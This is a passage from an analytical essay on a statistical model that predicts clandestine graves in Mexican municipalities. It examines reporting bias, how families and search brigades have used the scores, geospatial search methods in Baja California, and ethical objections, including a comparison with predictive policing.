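A is twice as likely as B to have a grave. If graves in both places are equally likely to be reported, the percentages are too low but A still ranks first. If reporters avoid A so much that a grave in B is more than twice as likely to be reported, B ranks first.

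The second situation is a realistic worry. Ball told Savchuk that some places have no data because "the people who do the reporting risk getting killed". If the groups that bury the most bodies also frighten off the most reporters, reports will be least likely where graves are most common.

Held-out tests can't detect this problem, because the codes in the test half come from the same newspapers as those in the training half. A model that ranked B above A would score well, because it would correctly predict which municipality appears in the press.

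The three-mention rule adds to the distortion. The press count for 2016 covers only five states, but the cases left out for that year come from 13 states. They include a report of 50 graves in El Mante, Tamaulipas, and another of a grave with 80 bodies in Delicias, Chihuahua.

Adding prosecutors' records helps if they cover graves that the press misses. Suppose prosecutors record half of all graves in both municipalities, regardless of press coverage. When reporters avoid A, at least one source would then record an existing grave 60% of the time in A and 90% of the time in B. The chance of a recorded grave becomes 36% in A and 27% in B, so A correctly ranks above B. But if prosecutors in A record only the graves that newspapers have already covered, A stays at 12% and still ranks below B.

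In Mexico, press and prosecutors' counts fill gaps in each other. The press count has no graves in Oaxaca for 2009 to 2014, while the state's prosecutor reported 29 between 2006 and 2017. For 2023 and 2024, the prosecutors of Querétaro and Yucatán reported none, but the press recorded six in Querétaro and two in Yucatán.

Some graves will be in neither source. If an armed group keeps everyone off a piece of land, reporters and prosecutors are equally unlikely to learn what is buried there, so a second source can't correct the ranking for graves like these.

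## Using the scores, and the ethical arguments

### Who has used the scores

In the clearest documented case, relatives of disappeared people in one border state used the scores to persuade local prosecutors to investigate, according to *All the Dead We Cannot See*, Katia Savchuk's 2018 profile of HRDAG in Pacific Standard. Savchuk doesn't name the state or say whether the investigation led to a grave. The partners also presented the model to the leaders of the federal government's newly created National Search Commission.

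HRDAG says on its project page that the models help families' groups decide where to search as well as argue their case. But Ruiz Reyes, Congram and colleagues (2025) write in *Where are they?*, a review of statistical methods for finding missing people, that civil society groups have used the municipal predictions to lobby the authorities in charge of searches, not to guide searches in the field. The review's account is probably right, because Jorge Ruiz Reyes, who coordinated the Iberoamericana's research on graves, helped produce the predictions and would have had good reason to mention a successful search. The only Mexican project in the review's table of successes came later and used a different method.

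The citizen platform was meant to make the predictions more widely available. According to its September 2021 launch statement, published by Vocero, the platform offered researchers and search collectives a prediction model alongside the grave records. When Data Cívica announced the platform's relaunch in August 2024, it described counts by municipality and a document repository but no predictions. The Plataforma Ciudadana de Fosas summary for 2023 and 2024 doesn't mention any either. The partners may have dropped the model or just stopped advertising it.

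### From a municipality to a place to dig

Even when the model correctly predicts that a municipality has hidden graves, a collective still has a large area to search. Mexican municipalities average about 800 square kilometres. If 100 volunteers each checked a strip five metres wide and five kilometres long every day, they would cover 2.5 square kilometres a day and need 320 days for an average municipality. Baja California has only seven municipalities in its 71,450 square kilometres, and an average one there would take the same volunteers more than 11 years. Collectives may also already know that a municipality has graves. In Tijuana, one of the seven, prosecutors reported 63 graves in 2024.

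The partners knew they needed finer data. In June 2022, Data Cívica, the Iberoamericana, the human rights organisation Elementa DDHH and CentroGeo, a geospatial research centre, published a method for narrowing the search within Baja California. They explain in Amnesty International's *Finding Clandestine Graves* that the state prosecutor gave them records of 144 graves, only 52 of which had coordinates.

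The team divided the state into small cells. It used road speeds, slope and vegetation to calculate the travel time to each cell from the nearest urban area, and it also calculated how often the cell would be in view from nearby roads. It expected graves to lie in "clandestine space", its term for land that is quick to reach by car but hard to see. Such land made up about 32% of the state but contained 41 of the 52 known graves (79%), about two and a half times as many as expected if killers had chosen sites at random.

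The graves also lay close together, on average 7 kilometres from their nearest neighbour instead of the 16 expected by chance. The team used this clustering to narrow the area further. They then added a satellite measure of plant growth, because a decomposing body releases nitrogen into the soil. But each pixel covers ten metres, so this measure can detect only large burials, of perhaps several dozen bodies.

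A year later, the team repeated the analysis with 160 located graves and reported the results in Amnesty International's *On the Path to Proving Our Model*. This time 144 of the graves lay in clandestine space, which now covered 17.2% of the state. The result was much better, but that space was still more than 12,000 square kilometres. The team had given maps of promising areas to a brigade of relatives and more than 100 volunteers, who searched for 15 days in April 2023 and found two clandestine graves with the maps' help. The team doesn't say how many of the mapped areas the brigade searched or what the brigade found elsewhere. Brigades also follow their own leads, so it is hard to tell how much the maps contributed.

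The UN Working Group on Enforced or Involuntary Disappearances, in *New technologies and enforced disappearances* (2023), called the results of the Baja California method "encouraging" and worth further analysis. Neither that praise nor the two finds should count as evidence for the 2017 model, because the method doesn't use the model's scores. Finding a grave on a hillside outside Tijuana also wouldn't show whether the model had ranked Mexico's municipalities correctly.

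Later work has supported only part of the reasoning behind clandestine space. Silván-Cárdenas and colleagues compared 30 map layers with grave locations in ten states. Travel time from urban streets was the most important layer, followed by nighttime brightness and population density. Visibility was less closely related to grave locations than the theory implied. The most useful layers also differed from state to state, so a map tuned to Baja California may work badly elsewhere.

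These methods are still subject to reporting bias. The Baja California team warned that authorities may observe only certain kinds of graves, such as those near cities. If officials mostly search close to town, travel time will look more important than it is.

Work on finer predictions continues. In October 2026, researchers from the Iberoamericana and the University of Notre Dame presented another method for predicting where searchers might find graves, according to Vanguardia's *¿Es posible predecir fosas clandestinas en México?* (2026). The method analyses spatial patterns and georeferenced maps and is intended for collectives and search brigades.

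### The case for publishing a score

If a municipality is too large to dig, the scores need another use. Ball says they let people discuss a subject that would otherwise be too dangerous to raise. "People know where the violence is, but nobody can say it openly," he told Savchuk. "There's no witness you can kill to silence a machine-learning model." He assumes that reporting graves is dangerous, that public data can point to places without exposing a witness, and that a published score puts pressure on officials.

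The UN Working Group on Enforced or Involuntary Disappearances found that relatives of disappeared people often live in fear of reprisals. Data Cívica gives the example of Guadalupe Aguilar's family. Her son's remains lay unidentified in a common grave, and her youngest daughter was murdered in 2022 at age 16. According to official investigations, the same gun was used the next year to kill Aguilar's friend Teresa Magueyal, another mother searching for a missing relative.

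Fear causes only some of the gaps in the records. When the platform's researchers requested data, some prosecutors sent illegible scans, or tables that didn't connect graves to municipalities and years. Better record-keeping would fix those gaps without a model.

Ball is also right that nobody can trace a score to an informant. The model uses public statistics and graves already on record, and each score covers a whole municipality, which may have many thousands of residents. But mothers who take a score to a prosecutor and volunteers who start digging are as visible as they would be without the model.

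This protection doesn't require machine learning. A table of homicide rates is also public and doesn't depend on a living witness, and a collective could have used one to make much the same case. The model does have the advantage of predicting where there are graves, which a prosecutor can investigate. Beyond that, its value for advocacy depends largely on whether its less obvious predictions, such as Españita, are right.

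There is little evidence that the scores put pressure on officials. The border state is one success, but few details are available. Elsewhere, prosecutors have ignored much stronger evidence than a probability. Prosecutors in Guanajuato and Chiapas told researchers from the Plataforma Ciudadana de Fosas that they had no record of clandestine graves, according to the 2021 launch statement. In 2023 and 2024, the platform counted 91 press-reported graves in Guanajuato and 30 in Chiapas. Hidalgo's prosecutor refused a request for data partly on the ground that the law defines no specific crime of "clandestine graves".

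A score might still help where officials are willing to search but must choose among many places, or where reporters keep asking why nobody has searched. But exaggerating its accuracy could easily weaken its influence. If a collective tells a prosecutor that a municipality has a 90% chance of a grave and the search finds nothing, the prosecutor has an excuse to ignore the next request. HRDAG makes this more likely by describing predictions as "perfect", which leads people to expect a success rate that the tests never established.

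### Objections and replies

There is little published criticism of this model specifically. Ruiz Reyes and colleagues discuss biased data and false hopes across the field, and the UN Working Group discusses search technology in general. Several other objections follow from how the model works, but nobody seems to have published them.

Officials may treat a low score as proof that a municipality has no graves. Reporting bias makes that conclusion unsafe, but a prosecutor who already denies that there are graves would have a reason to cite the score. The partners could reply that they use the scores to call for searches, never to rule them out, and HRDAG's guidance covers only high scores. They could also publish only the highest-scoring municipalities, which would help a little, but anyone could still infer that a municipality missing from the list had scored lower.

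Searches guided by past reports could also worsen the bias in those reports. Ruiz Reyes and colleagues warn that predictive methods have to account for biased data, though they don't work through the consequences for this model. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 northern municipalities and 40 of 100 southern ones have graves, but the press has reported them in 20 northern municipalities and only 10 southern ones. A model trained on these reports will tend to favour places that resemble the north. Collectives then search ten more northern municipalities and find graves in three. The record now includes 23 northern municipalities and 10 southern ones, so the next version of the model will favour the north more strongly, even though the south began with more undiscovered cases (30 against 20).

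The seven unsuccessful searches would not appear in the model's data. A municipality stays unlabelled whether searchers have spent a month there and found nothing or nobody has ever looked, so the model cannot learn from unsuccessful searches. Collectives could limit the problem by recording these searches and reserving some of their time for low-scoring places. Tips from relatives also help because they don't come from the model. Ruiz Reyes and colleagues add that municipal models can reveal bias in the sources. For example, if a municipality scores high with official records but low with press reports, local newspapers may be missing some graves.

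Ruiz Reyes and colleagues treat false hope as the most serious harm. They warn that untested methods can raise unfounded expectations, with "serious negative consequences" for families. A relative who hears "90%" may not realise that the true chance of a grave could be far lower, or that a grave may hold somebody else. After 43 students disappeared in Iguala, Guerrero, in 2014, federal prosecutors exhumed 39 bodies from nearby clandestine graves within a few weeks, but none were the students, according to Human Rights Watch (2019).

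This risk is a reason to explain the scores properly, not necessarily to withhold them. Many relatives have spent years judging uncertain tips, and it would be patronising to assume they can't cope with a probability, but they need to know what it means. Ruiz Reyes and colleagues recommend that families be able to understand an analysis and seek another interpretation of it. That is difficult here because the partners have published only some of the model's variables.

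Relatives who search municipalities with high scores could also be in danger. No source makes this objection to the 2017 model, but its predictors include homicides and drug laboratories, so municipalities with high scores will often be violent. The partners' best reply is that they want the government to do the searching. That is a good answer if officials go, but relatives may go alone if they don't, and HRDAG also presents the scores as a guide for relatives. The danger seems hypothetical so far, since Ruiz Reyes and colleagues report no use of the municipal scores in the field.

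Perpetrators might also read the predictions and bury bodies elsewhere. This too is an inference, and no published critic seems to have raised it about the model. The risk isn't very worrying at the municipal scale, because killers would have to take bodies to another municipality to avoid a high score, and that wouldn't hide the graves they had already dug. Detailed maps are more worrying. The Baja California team's online application shows potential search areas, which someone choosing a burial site could then avoid. Sharing such maps only with search brigades would reduce the risk but also make the method harder for outsiders to check.

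Another worry is that officials will trust a model over relatives' knowledge, which has a much better record. Human Rights Watch credits collectives with recovering more than 160 bodies around Iguala, 200 in Sinaloa and 300 in Veracruz. Eduardo Santana, who directs the University of Guadalajara's Museum of Environmental Sciences, estimates that information from searching mothers leads to more than 60% of the graves found. He describes in Aristegui Noticias' *Ciencia y ‘saberes nacidos desde el dolor’ ayudan a localizar fosas clandestinas* how the mothers look for changes in plants, soil and insects, then push a rod into the ground and smell the rod.

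Ruiz Reyes and colleagues write that data analysis must "complement, but never replace" the experience of relatives and investigators, and the UN Working Group says that new technology cannot entirely replace traditional methods. Santana's team has tested one way to complement them. It buried pigs in experimental plots and found that a drone could detect the graves by their lower temperature at about five in the morning, but not at midnight. Santana says such methods have helped locate graves in at least three cases. The model scores whole municipalities, so it can't replace what relatives know about particular sites. The risk is that officials might misuse the scores, for instance by doubting a mother's good tip because her municipality has a low score.

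The UN Working Group raises a broader concern about search technology, most of which is designed to find remains. It says searches should presume the disappeared person is alive, and it wants more money and effort to go into the first stages after a disappearance. According to Data Cívica, 59.4% of the 370,198 people who had ever entered Mexico's register by July 2025 had later turned up alive. A map of likely graves can't help someone who is still in captivity, which is a reason not to let grave prediction take resources from urgent searches for the living. This is no objection to searching for people who disappeared years ago.

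### Is this predictive policing?

In 2016 two HRDAG researchers, Kristian Lum and William Isaac, criticised a similar use of statistics in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. They applied one such algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It directed police mainly to neighbourhoods where officers had already recorded many drug crimes, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was much more widespread. The extra patrols would then produce more records from the same neighbourhoods.

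The grave model has the same weakness because it learns where people have recorded graves. No source in the debate over the Mexican model seems to have compared the two directly, but HRDAG's criticism of one raises the question of why it built the other.

The best reason to judge the grave model differently from predictive policing is that its mistakes harm the people who choose to act on it. When predictive policing wrongly singles out a neighbourhood, residents who never agreed to take part face more stops and arrests. When the grave model wrongly singles out a municipality, searchers waste time, take risks and may be bitterly disappointed. Those harms are serious, but relatives can weigh them and decide not to go. The collectives also want to use the predictions to make the state perform a duty it has neglected, whereas police use predictions to exercise power over people.

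This answer is weaker for the places the model misses. A family in a municipality that reporters avoid never agreed to a low score and may not know about it. If officials search elsewhere because of the score, the bias harms the family just as it harms residents of an over-policed neighbourhood, but through too little attention from the state instead of too much.

HRDAG can reject predictive policing and still use high scores to ask for searches without contradicting itself, because a model far too unreliable to justify an arrest may be good enough to justify sending a search team. Using low scores to refuse searches would be much harder to defend, because prosecutors who had failed to record graves could then use the resulting gaps in the data as a reason not to look.
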